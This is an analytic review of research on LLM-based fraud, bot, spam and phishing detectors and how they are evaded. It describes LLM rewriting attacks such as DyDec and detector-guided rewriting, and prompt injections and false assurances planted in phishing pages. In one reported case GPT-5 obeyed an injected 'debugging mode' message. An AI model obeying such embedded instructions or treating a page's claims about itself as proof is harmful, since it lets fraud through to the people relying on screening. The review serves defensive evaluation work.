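Pan and colleagues also did not rewrite a text and compare the model's evidence before and after. They compared how similar neighbours are with and without semantic camouflage, but across datasets that differ in much more than camouflage. They did not report how often the LLM's evidence was wrong, so the link between missing cues and wrong evidence is only inferred from the final scores.

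Pan and colleagues also tested a modified version of CoLL. They used GPT-4o mini instead of the two Llama models Xu and colleagues used, and applied the system to reviews and profiles instead of papers and books. CoLL's published prompts are written to check whether a paper or book strays from its topic. Pan and colleagues don't give the prompts they used instead, and a poor adaptation could lower the score even if the fraudsters' writing had no effect.

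Tuning may also explain part of CAMERA's lead. CAMERA trains for 15 rounds on Instagram and AmazonVideo, 450 on YelpChi and 1,200 on Reddit, and two other settings vary up to a hundredfold between datasets. Pan and colleagues show a search that compares values of those two settings by AUROC, which requires labels that this kind of detector is supposed to do without. If they chose the settings that way and tuned the other detectors less carefully, CAMERA had an advantage in the comparison.

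### What the labels mark

The CAMERA paper calls the positive cases in all four datasets fraudsters. It doesn't define the labels, but the papers that describe the data do.

| Dataset | Text the detector reads | What the label separates |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | A user's last three posts | Users with above-median post scores from the rest |
| Instagram | A user's profile introduction | Commercial accounts from ordinary ones |
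| AmazonVideo | A product review | Unhelpful reviews from helpful ones |
| YelpChi | A hotel or restaurant review | Reviews that Yelp filtered out from those it recommended |

For Reddit and Instagram, Pan and colleagues cite *GLBench* (2024), a collection of test datasets that took both from *Can GNN be Good Adapter for LLMs?* (2024). That paper averages the scores of each Reddit user's past posts and labels users above the median as popular. Its Instagram data consists of follow lists, profile introductions and commercial-account tags collected through Instagram's public interface. Neither popularity nor a commercial tag indicates fraud, and the owner of a commercial account usually wants people to know that it sells something.

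The Reddit label splits users in half, so it is unsuitable for testing a detector that assumes fraudsters are rare. The original data has 33,434 users, and Pan and colleagues' version has 18,574. Those counts are consistent with keeping all 16,717 users from one half and 1,857 from the other, which would make the smaller group a tenth of the total. If so, the "fraudsters" are a sample of either well-liked or less well-liked posters, and Pan and colleagues don't say which.

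*From Few-Shot to Zero-Shot* (2026) uses a different Reddit dataset that is easy to confuse with this one. It is a network of forum interactions in which the anomalies are users whom Reddit banned. A ban doesn't prove fraud, but it is a much better sign of misconduct than a low post score.

The two review datasets are closer to the subject. In *DGP*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) use an AmazonVideo dataset with the same 37,126 reviews and say that each is labelled helpful or unhelpful, but an unhelpful review can still be honest.

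YelpChi is the only one of the four datasets whose label was meant to mark deception. According to *GCTAM* (2026), its "spam" reviews are those Yelp's filter removed. A detector that scores well on YelpChi therefore agrees with Yelp's filter, including where the filter is wrong. The filter may also use account records that don't appear in the review text.

On Reddit and Instagram, the benchmark can't show that fraudsters who imitate ordinary users defeat an LLM, because nobody has identified any fraudsters in the data. A simpler explanation for low scores there is that the accounts are hard to classify, even for trained models. *Can GNN be Good Adapter for LLMs?* trained many models on labelled examples from both networks, and they reached an AUROC of only 59 to 66% on Instagram and an accuracy of 57 to 67% on Reddit, where guessing gives 50%. A profile introduction is about a sentence long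 and often doesn't reveal whether the account is commercial.

One of that paper's checks suggests that the LLM had little information about what to look for. Llama 2 processed Reddit posts followed by a question, and a small classifier was trained on the numbers it computed. Accuracy was 61.2% when the question concerned the user's style, 61.0% with an irrelevant line about liking apples, and 62.0% with no question.

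### Scores at and below 50%

CoLL scored 50.3% on AmazonVideo, which is indistinguishable from guessing because its score varied by more than a point between runs. On Instagram it scored 44.0%, which is worse than guessing. In 56 of every 100 pairs of one positive and one negative account, it gave the negative account the higher score. Reversing its ranking would give 56.0%, 2.2 points below CAMERA's 58.2%.

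An AUROC reliably below 50% therefore means that the ranking is informative but reversed. In the clearest example, CAMERA's AUROC on YelpChi was 39.9% when Pan and colleagues replaced its text encoder with simple word counts. Reversing the ranking would give 60.1%, almost as good as the full system's 61.7%, but a site with no labelled cases wouldn't know to reverse it.

On Instagram, the direction depends partly on which group is called positive. The label separates commercial accounts from ordinary ones, and neither group consists of fraudsters. If the other group were called positive, CoLL's 44.0% would become 56.0% with the same judgments.

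CoLL's scoring rule can also rank accounts backwards, because it gives high scores to nodes that don't match their neighbours. If commercial accounts tend to follow similar commercial accounts, they match their neighbours well and get low scores. This can happen even if all the LLM's evidence is correct, because the error comes from assuming that bad accounts look out of place.

AUROC also makes CAMERA, the winner, look stronger than it would be in use. Guessing would give an average precision equal to the share of positive cases, which Li and colleagues count as 11.8% for AmazonVideo and 13.2% for the Yelp data, which has the same number of reviews as YelpChi. CoLL's average precision was 12.0% on AmazonVideo and 12.5% on Yelp, no better than guessing. CAMERA reached 17.4% and 18.5%, about one and a half times what guessing would achieve, but an analyst who relied on it would still look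 mostly at the wrong reviews.

### Misled or uninformed

Fraudsters who imitate ordinary users still leave some cues in their text that a model can find. Li and colleagues trained an LLM, Qwen3 8B, on about 1,300 labelled reviews from each dataset, showing it every review without its neighbours. It reached an AUROC of 71.2% on the Yelp data and 71.8% on AmazonVideo. On two private datasets of shop profiles from ByteDance, the same approach reached 68.0% and 96.4%, so the strength of the cues in the profiles appears to have differed widely between the two.

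CAMERA's own results also weaken the case that imitation leaves an LLM with nothing to find. Its AUROC on YelpChi was 61.7% with OpenAI's text encoder, compared with 53.8% with an older, smaller one. A better encoder would hardly help if fraudsters had already removed all the clues from their text. Pan and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the remaining cues are subtle.

An LLM without labelled examples can interpret an ordinary-looking review, but it can't identify which of the review's features are associated with rejection by Yelp's filter or a lack of helpful votes.

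In one fraud detector, an LLM summarises neighbouring reviews before another LLM judges the target. When Li and colleagues, who built it, changed the instruction from a plain summary to one focused on signs of fraud, AUROC fell from 84.3% to 70.7% on the Yelp data and from 77.3% to 73.7% on AmazonVideo, even though the reviews were the same. Focusing on what the LLM associates with fraud made the summaries less useful for predicting these labels, and an evidence generator relies on the same kind of association.

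"Uninformed" therefore describes the LLM in the CAMERA comparison better than "misled" does. The comparison is decent evidence that CoLL doesn't transfer well to reviews and social networks. To show that imitation misled the LLM, a study would need fraudsters whom the LLM had judged correctly before they changed their style.

### Direct tests on fake reviews

Imitation may still mislead LLMs, and the best way to check is with tests where researchers know which reviews are fake. Of these, the study by Meng and colleagues comes closest to semantic camouflage, because ChatGPT-o1 was told to match the style of real Amazon reviews when it wrote the fakes. Seven LLMs caught about 9% of the fakes. ChatGPT-o1 judged each of its own 25 fakes three times and recognised a fake in one of the 75 judgments.

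The human participants caught 35.8% of the fakes, many more than the models did, but they also flagged 34.2% of the genuine reviews. They were more suspicious than the models but hardly any better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. The higher a review's star rating, the more likely they were to call it fake, whether or not it was.

The fake reviews seem to have misled the LLMs more clearly than anything in the CAMERA comparison did. On average, the seven models flagged about 17% of the genuine reviews, nearly twice the share of fakes they flagged. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that flagged reviews often, flagged 61% of the genuine ones and 31% of the fakes. The models' tendency to rate longer reviews as genuine probably contributed, because the fakes averaged 66 words and the genuine reviews 36. A few very long fakes account for much of that difference, however. The models' average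 confidence in their answers was 86%, compared with 67% for people.

The study is small and has no matching set of fakes written without the instructions to imitate, so it can't show how much the imitation added. The models also had to decide whether a person or a machine wrote each review, not whether the review was honest. The test would count the paid reviewer with the hot handle as real, and it would count a genuine customer's review of a true experience as fake if a chatbot wrote it up.

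Kostin and colleagues' system, from November 2026, is a less direct test because the LLM gets a lot of help. A trained classifier first estimates the probability that a review is fake. If the estimate is below 0.3 or above 0.7, the system accepts the classifier's answer. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B decides, using the classifier's estimate, the three most similar reviews from a large Yelp collection, and the share of fakes among the 20 most similar. The next table compares the classifier alone with the full system. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake.

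| Test | Catch rate, classifier | Catch rate, with LLM | Precision, classifier | Precision, with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants, familiar data | 68.8% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Hotels, new data | 60.1% | 45.4% | 16.8% | 19.7% |
| Hotels, after extra training | 61.4% | 33.3% | 21.3% | 35.2% |
| Machine-written fakes, new data | 68.2% | 57.9% | 56.1% | 63.9% |
| Machine-written fakes, after extra training | 92.8% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 80.7% |

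The 92.8% result shows that a classifier can catch most machine-written reviews once trained on examples from the same source. But those fakes came from GPT-2 and another early language model, and are probably much easier to spot than the ones ChatGPT-o1 wrote for Meng and colleagues.

In all five tests, adding the LLM lowered the catch rate and raised precision, which means it mostly cleared reviews that the classifier had flagged. The retrieved reviews may account for part of this change, because Kostin and colleagues added them at the same step. Where they tested the change in F1, a measure that combines catch rate and precision, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

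The tradeoff is easiest to see in the hotel review results after extra training, where about a tenth of the reviews were fake. For every 100 fakes, the classifier alone caught 61 and wrongly flagged about 226 genuine reviews. With the LLM, the system caught 33 and wrongly flagged about 61. Adding the LLM would help many honest customers who write in clichés, but it would also help paid reviewers whose text had left the classifier undecided.

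## Posts and messages rewritten to avoid detection

To test rewriting attacks, researchers take an account or message that a detector already flags, have an LLM reword it, and run the detector again. This allows a before-and-after comparison, which the CAMERA tests lacked because their fraudsters wrote like ordinary customers from the start.

Suppose the owner of tidyhome_84 rewords the ten reviews and the suspicion score falls from 78 to 35, while several reruns on the old reviews still give about 78. Nothing else about the account has changed, so the rewording caused the 43-point drop.

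The experiments use four kinds of rewriting, which differ in what the rewriting LLM has to work with:

- In plain rewriting, it gets only the text and a request to make it sound genuine.
- In rewriting by example, it also gets posts by genuine users to imitate.
- In detector-guided rewriting, it gets a detector's score for each draft and revises the draft to lower the score.
- In feature-guided rewriting, it gets traits that separate suspicious text from genuine text, such as topic or mood.

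Detector-guided rewriting doesn't require access to the site's own detector. Feng and colleagues trained a small classifier to guide the LLM's revisions, and the classifier's scores for the drafts fell steadily over five rounds.

### Rewritten social media accounts

In 2024, Feng and colleagues tested rewriting on TwiBot-20, a public collection of Twitter accounts labelled as bots or humans. Bots are automated accounts and not necessarily fraudulent, but their operators have the same reason to avoid detection as fraudsters do. Two LLMs, LLaMA2 70B and ChatGPT, rewrote the bots' posts. In other runs, the LLMs chose accounts for the bots to follow or unfollow.

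The researchers compared two older detectors, BotPercent and BotRGCN, with an ensemble of five ChatGPT models they had trained on 1,000 labelled accounts. Each of the five models saw a different selection of metadata, posts and links, and then they voted. On average, BotPercent's accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points (10.9% of its original accuracy), BotRGCN's by 5.7 points (7.7%), and the ensemble's by 2.3 points.

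Those averages also mix rewritten posts with changed links. Separating them gives a different picture:

| Detector | Accuracy, unaltered | Average, rewritten posts only | Average, all manipulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotPercent | 75.5% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| BotRGCN | 73.7% | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| LLM ensemble | 89.9% | 88.2% | 87.6% |

BotRGCN, a graph neural network, lost only 1.7 points on rewritten posts, the same as the LLM ensemble. Most of BotRGCN's overall loss came from changed links. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 29.6%, is BotRGCN's loss in F1 when an LLM changed whom the bots followed but not their posts.

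The argument that LLMs resist rewriting better than older detectors therefore depends on the comparison with BotPercent, whose accuracy before the attack is uncertain. The paper reports it as 75.5% in the attack results but 84.5% in the main comparison, where 75.5% is another detector's accuracy. The ensemble is the more accurate detector before and after the attack, but this experiment is weak evidence that it is also harder to mislead.

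Detector-guided rewriting hurt detection the most of the four kinds. ChatGPT lowered the practice classifier's scores more than LLaMA2 did, but the ensemble's accuracy fell further with LLaMA2's rewrites (to 85.0%) than with ChatGPT's (to 88.6%). Feng and colleagues suggest that a ChatGPT detector may recognise traces of ChatGPT's writing.

Two years later, Orenstein and Birman got much worse results from the same collection in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026). They sampled 1,000 bots and 1,000 genuine accounts and asked three small models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, to classify each account from its metadata and tweets. None of the models was trained for the task. The same models also did the rewriting.

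Gemma's accuracy fell from 89% to 57% under the strongest rewrites, and Llama's fell from 91% to 81%. Calling everyone human would score 50% here, so the catch rate is more informative. With equal numbers of bots and genuine accounts, the two are related by

```
accuracy = (catch rate + 100% − false alarm rate) / 2
```

On unaltered accounts, Gemma caught 86.5% of the bots and flagged 8% of the genuine users, for a balanced accuracy of (86.5 + 92) / 2 = 89.25%. The next table shows the catch and false alarm rates for each attack, averaged over the three rewriting models. The last three rows are prompt injections, which leave the original tweets in place and add text that the model treats as an instruction.

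| What the bots' text contained | Gemma, bots caught | Gemma, false alarms | Llama, bots caught | Llama, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 86.5% | 8.0% | 99.3% | 17.7% |
| Plain rewriting | 34.0% | 6.4% | 77.0% | 15.0% |
| Rewriting by example | 35.9% | 8.7% | 91.4% | 12.9% |
| Detector-guided rewriting | 22.1% | 7.6% | 87.9% | 16.5% |
| Feature-guided rewriting | 22.2% | 7.5% | 78.2% | 13.9% |
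| Injection aimed at the verdict | 0.1% | 8.0% | 12.3% | 17.7% |
| Injection aimed at making the model refuse | 2.1% | 8.0% | 31.4% | 17.7% |
| Injection aimed at endless output | 1.6% | 8.0% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

After feature-guided rewriting, Gemma missed at least 74% of the bots it had previously caught. When Mistral did the rewriting, Gemma flagged 6.5% of the bots and 6.4% of the genuine users, so it barely distinguished between them. Injection was even more damaging, with Llama flagging genuine users at about nine times the rate of bots whose tweets contained the endless-output injection.

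Mistral isn't in the table because it originally caught only 4.5% of the bots, but its rewrites hurt detection the most overall. Among plain rewrites, Llama was fooled most often by its own, the opposite of what one would expect if models reliably recognised their own writing.

The false alarm rates help show whether the attacks altered only the bots. They match the original run exactly under injection, as expected if the genuine accounts were unchanged, but move by up to six points under rewriting. Something about the genuine accounts, or how the models processed them, must have changed too. Orenstein and Birman selected almost 200,000 of more than 3 million tweets for rewriting, but don't say whether a rewritten account kept its other tweets. If it didn't, the models also had less text to judge.

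In a second check, about six months after the original run, the researchers repeated the test without any attack. Gemma's catch rate had fallen from 86.5% to 64.9%, and Llama's from 99.3% to 84.0%. They suggest that updates to the models may be responsible. The measured effect of rewriting therefore depends on which run is used as the baseline. Feature-guided rewriting lowers Gemma's catch rate by 64 points against the original run and by 43 against the repeat, a large drop either way. Plain rewriting lowers Llama's by 22 points against the original run but only 7 against the repeat.

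### Why the two account studies disagree

Training is one likely reason. Feng and colleagues had trained ChatGPT on labelled accounts. Judging posts alone, it got 56.6% right with a few examples in its prompt and 76.7% after training. Without this training, a model has to rely on the general patterns it has learned to associate with bots. The LLM that rewrites the posts has probably learned the same patterns, so it can remove them.

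The detectors also received different evidence. One of the ensemble's five members used only metadata, so rewriting posts could not change its vote, and two others also used the account's links. Orenstein and Birman put the metadata and the tweets into a single prompt and left out links. The model therefore weighed a few lines about follower counts and creation dates against a long run of tweets that the bot's operator controlled.

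Model size may matter too, since ChatGPT is presumably much larger than an 8-billion-parameter model. But size doesn't explain the scores on unaltered accounts, where LLaMA2 70B reached at most 73% without training in the 2024 study and the much smaller Llama 3 8B reached 91% in the later one. Neither study varied training, evidence and size one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. A site that uses a small, untrained model on text alone would probably get results closer to Gemma's than to the ensemble's.

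### Reworded spam and scam messages

A detector has less evidence for judging a message than an account because a message often has no history or links. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, on 100 spam text messages and 300 items from a second spam collection. Only the items that each model had flagged correctly were attacked.

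The paper's main attack, DyDec, automates detector-guided rewriting. One LLM explains why the detector probably flagged the message, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the message. The system then checks whether the detector still flags the result and whether its meaning is close enough to the original. If necessary, it tries again, up to eight times. A simpler version, StaDec, skips the explanation and gives the rewriting LLM the same instructions every time.

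Even if a platform hides its detector's reasons from users, a fraudster could still ask another LLM what looks suspicious about a message.

The next table shows catch rates calculated from the reported success rates and each model's results on the original messages. It includes two earlier attacks that the researchers ran for comparison, one using small edits such as typos and synonyms and the other using a prompt injection.

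| Version of the spam | GPT-4o, text messages | Llama 3 70B, text messages | GPT-4o, second collection | Llama 3 70B, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Small edits | 98% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Rewritten by StaDec | 74% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| Rewritten by DyDec | 48% | 35% | 50% | 38% |
| Prompt injection | 99% | 60% | 95% | 32% |

Small edits such as typos and synonyms had almost no effect on detection by these models, so a fraudster has to change what the message seems to be about or how it tries to persuade the reader. Guided rewriting did this well enough to get about half of the spam past GPT-4o. It cost about 7 cents per message with DyDec and 1.5 cents with StaDec.

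The injection that fooled Llama had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Sultana and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's training, which teaches it to prioritize the operator's instructions over text from users. That training does not protect against rewriting, because a reworded message contains no instructions for the model to ignore.

In the attack as tested, a fraudster who wants eight attempts at each message must learn after each one whether the detector flagged it, and a platform can make that slow or expensive. The fraudster can avoid this problem by testing rewrites on one detector and reusing the successful ones on another. Of the text messages that had fooled GPT-4o or Llama, 82% to 86% also fooled a separate classifier that wasn't used during the rewriting. However, that classifier caught only 90% of the original spam and was probably easier to fool than another large model would be.

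None of these figures come with a false alarm rate for the spam detectors, since the test contained only spam.

Sultana and colleagues tested a defence that asks an LLM whether someone has tampered with a text. It missed 92% to 100% of the rewritten messages across all their tasks, which also covered hate speech, toxic comments and false news. It caught all the cruder prompt injections, with no false alarms.

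On spam, the check was arguably worse than useless, because in seven of eight comparisons it flagged a larger share of the untouched messages than of the rewritten ones. For example, GPT-4o flagged 7.8% of the original text messages as tampered with, but none of DyDec's versions. Original spam messages are full of odd phrasing and urgent demands, which the rewriting removes. Orenstein and Birman had more success with a similar question about bots. Llama flagged 80% to 92% of the accounts with plain rewrites, but it also flagged 37% of the unaltered accounts, far too many for its answer to serve as evidence on its own.

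Scam messages written to start a conversation give similar results. Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, had GPT-4 write 126 scams with less urgency, a more professional tone and fewer obvious warning signs. They compared how well three models detected these and 530 ordinary scams, giving each model a few labelled examples in its prompt.

| Model | Ordinary scams caught | Reworded scams caught | Reworded scams caught, with reworded examples in the prompt |
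|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 70% | 73% |

The losses of 13 to 15 points are smaller than DyDec's, as one would expect from rewriting without repeated attempts. They are also less certain because they come from comparing two sets of messages rather than each message with its own rewrite.

Showing the models examples of reworded scams recovered much of the loss for GPT-3.5 and Claude. Judging by the reported accuracy and precision, it also raised the false alarm rate, from roughly 36% to 42% for Claude, 9% to 11% for GPT-3.5, and 45% to 51% for Llama. Llama caught only three more scams in every hundred, too small a gain to justify the extra false alarms.

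Training a model worked better than giving it examples. *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up using the same test set, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 messages, a third of them reworded scams. The trained model was 87% accurate, compared with 59% for the untrained version and 78% for GPT-3.5. Most of the improvement was in false alarms, which fell from about 51% to 9%, while the share of scams caught rose from 73% to 82%. Accuracy rose to 90% when four simple classifiers decided the cases they agreed on and Llama decided the rest.

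This result may not hold for a new style of rewriting. The training and test messages came from the same kinds of public source, and the researchers used nearly the same rewriting guidelines for both. A simple method that labels each message by finding the most similar ones in the training data got 86% on its own. That is almost as good as the trained LLM, so the test messages probably resemble the training messages closely.

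### Disguised characters in Chinese fraud text

Real fraudsters change their writing style, and some of the best records of this come from the Chinese web. In *CHIFRAUD*, Tang, Zou and colleagues (2025) collected 59,106 fraudulent texts and 352,328 normal ones between June 2022 and June 2023. The fraudulent texts advertise things like gambling, fake certificates and illegal loans, and direct readers to a private contact.

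People who write these posts and messages disguise words that a filter might look for. They replace a character with one that looks or sounds the same, scatter symbols between characters, and surround the offer with unrelated text. A Chinese reader can still recognise the name of the messaging app WeChat when it is spelled with the wrong characters, much as an English reader can understand "c@ll me". The disguises also change over time, and a 2023 example spells WeChat differently from one in 2022.

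Tang and colleagues trained several detectors on texts from 2022, then tested them on other texts from that year and on texts from 2023. The detector that did best on the 2022 texts, a language model designed for Chinese characters and their pronunciation, fell from an average F1 of 0.93 to 0.57. Some of that drop came from assigning fraud to the wrong category. Based on the published figures, the share of fraud texts it recognised as fraud of any kind fell from about 99% to about 40%. Its false alarm rate stayed near 0.2%, so the operator could not have noticed the decline from how it handled normal texts.

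ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had no training on these texts, scored almost the same in both years, with an F1 of 0.96 for 2022 and 0.94 for 2023. A detector that has memorised last year's disguises needs training on the new ones, while a general model can often work out what an odd spelling stands for. Training helped in the bot and scam studies, but training on labelled fraud seems to help much less against changes that don't resemble the training data than against those that do.

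The decline isn't all due to disguises. Gambling rose from 14% of the fraudulent texts to 26%, and new kinds of fraud appeared, including gun sales and surrogacy. The later texts also weren't rewrites of the earlier ones. Experts labeled only texts that an earlier classifier had marked as suspicious, so ChatGPT's steady score doesn't cover disguised fraud that the classifier missed.

### Scams that persist over several messages

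A scammer can also keep writing if the first message doesn't work. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests models against this persistence with 2,141 fraudulent messages, emails and posts in English and Chinese, which an LLM generated from 146 real cases. Each has three follow-ups. The first adds credentials, the second adds time pressure and the third adds an emotional appeal. If the tested model's reply requests more details, it gets the next follow-up. The model fails if it hasn't identified the fraud after all four messages.

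Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised and resisted the fraud most often, in 93% of cases, and GLM-3 Turbo least often, in 39%. GPT-4o did so in 75%. Most of the 15 models did better in English than in Chinese.

The results depended heavily on the role the prompt gave the model. GPT-4o resisted 77% of the fake job offers when it acted as an assistant advising a user, but only 1% when it played the person who had received the offer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 98% to 74%. The model is the scammer's target in the role-play half of the test, not a judge, so only the assistant half provides much evidence about fraud detection. Even in that half, nobody directly asks the model for a verdict on the message.

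The follow-ups are also written to persuade a victim rather than to avoid detection, and one that asks for bank details by 2:30 this afternoon is more suspicious than the message before it. The test can't show that repeated messages make a model easier to fool, because the published success measure is cumulative and can't fall from one message to the next. The test also contains no genuine job offers or bank notices, so it gives no false alarm rate.

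### Does the rewritten text still work?

A rewritten scam that no longer asks for anything will pass a detector, and should. Counting it as a successful attack exaggerates the danger. The studies handled this problem very differently:

| Study | How the researchers checked the rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4 rated how similar the content was, from 1 to 4 |
| Orenstein and Birman | They report no check |
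| Sultana and colleagues | An LLM rated similarity from 1 to 10 and rejected low scores; the researchers also read some examples |
| Chang and colleagues, 2024 | They told GPT-4 to keep the key content, and report no separate check |
| Tang and colleagues | The texts came from real fraudsters, so no check was necessary |

Feng and colleagues found that the rewrites generally kept the content of the bots' posts. The later bot study lacks this check, and the omission is more serious because the study found such large effects. Part of Gemma's sharp drop in performance could come from rewrites that turned spam into harmless chat.

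Among the spam study's examples, many of StaDec's rewrites for Llama were short fragments of the original message that the similarity check had wrongly accepted. This probably explains why StaDec, the simpler attack, seemed to beat DyDec there. Rewrites also often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put the originals back by hand, but they didn't test whether the detector would then flag the message again.

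When the researchers raised the required similarity from 5 to 7, DyDec's success rate on text messages fell from 63% to 41% against Llama but stayed at about 50% against GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o figures are more trustworthy. In the hate speech tests, where success rates reached 99%, the rewriting had often removed the insults, so a detector that passed those comments may have been right.

Similarity is also the wrong thing to measure. One common automatic score gave 0.96 to two sentences with opposite meanings, one about a project's complete success and the other about its complete failure. It gave only 0.83 to a spam message and a rewrite that invented a new story about billing but kept the phone number, and so would still earn the spammer money.

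Some rewrites of the scam messages from 2024 changed the offer, although Chang and colleagues describe them as preserving the original meaning. In one, a lender offering 2% interest became a New York firm offering 2% to 8%, with a different email address and phone number. In another, a vague offer of jobs for foreigners became a ten-week software internship with mentoring. The new versions might work just as well on a victim, since a scammer needs only a reply and can ask for money later. "Wrong number" scams also delay the request for money. A model that passes such a first message does so because it has too little information, not because the text misled it.

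A stricter test would list what the fraud needs to work, such as a link, a payment request or a way to reply, and count an attack as successful only if the rewritten text keeps all of it. This would limit some kinds of fraud more than others. A phishing message has to get someone to click, while the reviews by tidyhome_84 need only name the product and carry five stars, so the account's owner can reword everything else and still deliver what the seller paid for.

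## False assurances and instructions addressed to the model

A suspect can also keep the incriminating text and add to it. The owner of tidyhome_84 could keep all ten reviews and add a false assurance, which is a statement inside the judged material that the material is legitimate. For example, the profile could say that the account belongs to the site's own product-testing programme. The owner could also add a prompt injection, like those in the bot and spam tests, telling any AI system that reads the profile to call the account genuine.

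A false assurance gives the model bad evidence, which it accepts, while an injected instruction gives it a command, which it obeys. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the added text could be true. If tidyhome_84 did belong to a testing programme, six glowing reviews for one seller would look less suspicious, and a careful reviewer would want to check the membership. A command is neither true nor false, and it is no evidence that the account is honest. A model should therefore ignore the command but treat the assurance as an unproven claim.

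### A fake login page labelled as an exercise

Suppose a fake Microsoft login page contains a sentence saying that the page is part of a university's security training. Such sentences are sometimes true, because universities and companies do run these exercises. Hiding the sentence from visitors is only weak evidence that it is false, since the organisers of a real exercise would also hide it from the staff they were testing. Only outside evidence, such as confirmation from the university, can show whether the sentence is true.

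A filter that looks for commands can miss this sentence because it contains none. Training a model to put the operator's instructions first doesn't help much either, as it didn't against rewritten spam. The model can follow those instructions perfectly, weigh all the evidence on the page, and still reach the wrong verdict.

Filters can also miss commands that fit the surrounding text. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested whether LLMs could spot harmful instructions in the documentation that AI agents read when installing software. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 raised few false alarms but missed most of the harmful instructions, which looked like normal installation steps. The test used a minimal prompt. A more aggressive one would probably catch more harmful instructions but also flag more legitimate files.

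Many attempts combine false assurances with instructions. Someone might pose as an administrator in a note, say that the item has already been approved, and ask the model to pass it.

### 2,000 fake login pages

Phishing researchers have run the most detailed test of both kinds. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, built login pages imitating ten well-known brands, then inserted 25 different messages, one at a time, in eight locations. That made 10 × 25 × 8 = 2,000 pages. Four models received each page's source code, a screenshot and the web address, and had to decide whether it was phishing. The messages were of five kinds:

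- Five were false assurances that presented the page as research, training, a demonstration or a test.
- Eight gave the model a different role or standard, such as that of a hurried person or a weak detector.
- Four included forbidden requests, to make the model refuse to answer.
- Five asked for an answer in a form that the detection software couldn't read.
- Three demanded awkward or very long output.

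Every address was a random string of letters, and without these messages all four models recognised all ten pages in each of five trials. The failures in the first two rows of the table are therefore almost certainly due to the messages. The figures are attack success rates.

| Test | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pages, simple prompt | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
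| 2,000 pages, detailed prompt | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| Message in web address only, simple prompt | 20.0% | 33.5% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Message in web address only, detailed prompt | 1.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Real phishing pages, simple prompt | 52.0% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 67.1% |
| Real phishing pages, detailed prompt | 20.9% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 45.3% |

The simple prompt only asked whether the page was phishing. The detailed one explained how to inspect the address, appearance and code, which helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok 4 Fast worse on the 2,000 pages. On 250 ordinary websites, GPT-5's false alarm rate was 0.8% with the detailed prompt and 1.6% with the simple one, so it didn't improve by flagging everything.

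False assurances were the most effective kind of message. With the simple prompt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% of the time on Grok 4 Fast. Every message appeared on the same number of pages, so the other 20 messages must have averaged about 35% on GPT-5 and 57% on Grok 4 Fast.

GPT-5's explanations show that it can treat a page's assurances about itself as evidence. It described a page with the university research message as an experimental academic site that was not intended to collect personal data.

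In another answer, GPT-5 both accepted a false assurance and followed an instruction, which shows that the two can be hard to separate. The message told the model that it was in a debugging mode, and Koide and colleagues classed the message as an attempt to change the model's role. GPT-5 explained that, according to the message, the page was a harmless demonstration, and that it should therefore treat the page as safe for the test.

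The attack success rates also include refusals and malformed answers. One message asked for a reply in the style of a police dog, and GPT-5 wrote barking sounds where the software expected "true" or "false", though its explanation still listed the signs of phishing. Koide and colleagues counted this as a success because an automated system couldn't use the answer. The attack works if the system passes pages that have no valid verdict, but the phisher gains little if it blocks them or sends them to a person. Twelve of the 25 messages were meant to cause this kind of failure, so the overall rates probably overstate how often the models called a phishing page safe.

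In the web address tests, the researchers left the page unchanged and put five short messages in four parts of the address. These 200 cases still misled three of the four models. For the tests on real phishing pages, the researchers chose 25 that every model had recognised and made nine versions of each. They used only three of the five kinds of message, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for the 2,000 pages, but they show that the problem isn't limited to pages built in a laboratory.

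Narrower tasks were safer, but the model still failed on some pages. In a test with 40 pages, GPT-5 gave an unusable or wrong answer for 20% when asked whether the page requested login details, and for 12.5% when asked which brand it showed. Some wrong answers named an invented organisation from the added message. A system that used such an answer to look up the brand's genuine address would check the wrong organisation.

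All of these attacks used fixed messages that were not revised after a failure. The same team's defence, InjectDefuser, lowered the attack success rate on the 2,000 pages for every model, though by very different amounts.

### Text that people can't see

Visitors to a website see only part of what the site sends to the browser. The source code also contains programmers' comments, descriptions for search engines, and hidden elements. A detector that passes the source code to a model includes all of these as ordinary text. The site owner can therefore use them to address the model without alarming the victim.

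Giving the model only a screenshot would remove some of this text, but site owners can still use letters that are tiny or almost the same colour as the background, which people overlook and a model can read. In tests by Koide and colleagues, messages in parts of the code that the browser doesn't display generally worked better than messages on the visible page. Models that read images well were more susceptible to the visible messages, so an improvement that helps a model recognise a copied logo can also make it easier to mislead.

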